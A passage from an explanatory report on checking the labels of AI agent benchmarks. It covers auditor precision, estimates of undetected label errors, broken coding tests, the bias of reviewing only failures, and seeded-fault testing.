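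This precision depends on how common errors are. In BIRD Mini-Dev, the auditor flagged 46 examples without a valid reason, roughly one for every five correct examples. If it performed equally well on 1,000 tests of which only 80 had wrong labels, it would find about 69 of the wrong labels and wrongly flag about 180 good tests, so only 28% of its flags would be right. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Reading about 250 flagged tests is much less work than reading 1,000, but deleting them all unread would throw away about 180 good tests.

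Two separate searches can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. The auditor found 138 of the 161 errors that Arcwise found, or 86%, so the 228 confirmed errors it found may be about 86% of the total. That puts the total at about 266 (161 × 228 / 138), close to the 263 that Jin and colleagues eventually found. The real total is probably higher, because obvious errors are easy for both searches to find. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which tests another auditor, also cautions that experts' corrections don't necessarily include every defect.

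Asking the same auditor again adds little, because its answers are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated judgments. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, five answers from one auditor give about as much information as 1.7 independent answers.

### Tests that strong agents fail

If a strong agent keeps failing a test, the test itself may be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly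 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some of these tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading because they came from real software projects.

Zanoli and colleagues also examined only failures. Of the 81 failed tasks, 67 (82.7%) had at least one error in the benchmark. But each task contains many columns, and benchmark errors accounted for only 33.0% of the mismatched columns. The most common problem was an overly strict comparison. For example, the agent gave Aruba's economic growth rate as 0.0441, and the program marked it wrong because the stored answer was 4.41, the same rate written as a percentage.

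The researchers made the comparison more flexible and removed the 30 columns with unreliable answers. The same agent's score then rose from 46 of 203 tables correct (22.66%) to 66 (32.51%).

Some good answers probably still fail. Three engineers compared a sample of the agent's columns with the stored answers, without knowing how the program had scored them. The sample included 15 columns that still counted as wrong after the corrections, and a majority of the engineers judged seven of these equivalent to the stored answers. The audit had classified such columns as the agent's mistakes or as ambiguous. However, the sample is small, and the paper also reports that the program disagreed with the engineers on all 15, which can't be right if they judged only seven equivalent.

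More seriously, reviewing failures can't reveal a wrong label that the agent matched. If the shop's label wrongly requires a refund after eight days, an agent that gives the refund that early passes, and nobody reads the test. In the earlier example of two agents, agent B reproduced 60% of the wrong labels, so a review of its failures would find at most 40% of them. Also, correcting only the tests that an agent failed can raise its score but never lower it.

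Jin and colleagues avoided this by correcting a random sample of 100 BIRD examples, whether or not agents had passed them. They changed 48 and ran 16 agents on both versions. On average, 16.4 of an agent's answers went from wrong to right and 8.0 went from right to wrong, so the average score rose by 8.4 points. It would have risen by 16.4 if the researchers had corrected only the examples each agent failed.

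The corrections also changed the ranking. The agent CHESS rose from seventh place to a tie for first as its score rose from 62% to 81%, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The agent SFT CodeS-15B lost credit for two answers that contained the same mistake the annotators had made, leaving out the keyword that prevents duplicates from being counted. Across all 16 agents, the rankings before and after the corrections had a correlation of only 0.32.

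Wrong labels don't explain all of these changes. The researchers also rewrote 19 questions and corrected the notes for 17 examples, so the agents sometimes received different input. But the result is a good reason to read a random sample of passed tests as well as the failures.

### Seeded faults

For the last check, the team deliberately adds faults to copies of its agent to see whether the tests find them. AdaT²'s tests, for instance, found 12 of 16 such faults, and the four they missed showed which rules needed better tests.

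A test can detect a seeded fault even if its label is wrong. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly offers refunds after eight days instead of ten, and the extractor turns this behavior into a label. The team then seeds a fault by raising the threshold to thirty days. The agent now refuses a refund after eight days, so the test fails and counts as having detected the fault. But the test would also fail if somebody corrected the agent to follow the ten-day rule. Seeded faults therefore measure whether tests detect changes in the agent's behavior, not whether their labels are right.

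Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using only tests that people (for AgentEval) or the auditor (for AdaT²) had already judged valid. Their detection rates therefore don't measure how many of the original tests had wrong labels.

A missed fault doesn't always mean the test is flawed, either. AgentEval's tests caught fewer than half of the faults seeded in the retail agent's tools. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to the agent, which often worked out the correct value from the rest of the conversation when a tool returned a wrong one. To test the judge alone, they put an error into one reply in each of 89 recorded test runs. The judge detected an average of 74.3 of the 89 errors.

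Seeded faults can also make an auditor look more reliable than it is in ordinary use. In Lin and colleagues' AdaT² experiments, the auditor reported 79 faults in runs of AdaT²'s and AgentEval's tests on agents with seeded faults, and an expert confirmed 73 of them (92%). On the original agents, where real faults were rare, the expert confirmed 18 of 25 (72%).

A team could measure how well people and auditors check labels by planting errors in the labels. It could take 20 correctly labeled tests, change each label so that it contradicts the policy, and mix these tests in with the rest before the review. If the reviewers catch 15 of the 20, they probably miss at least a quarter of the real errors too, since planted errors are likely to be easier to spot than real ones.
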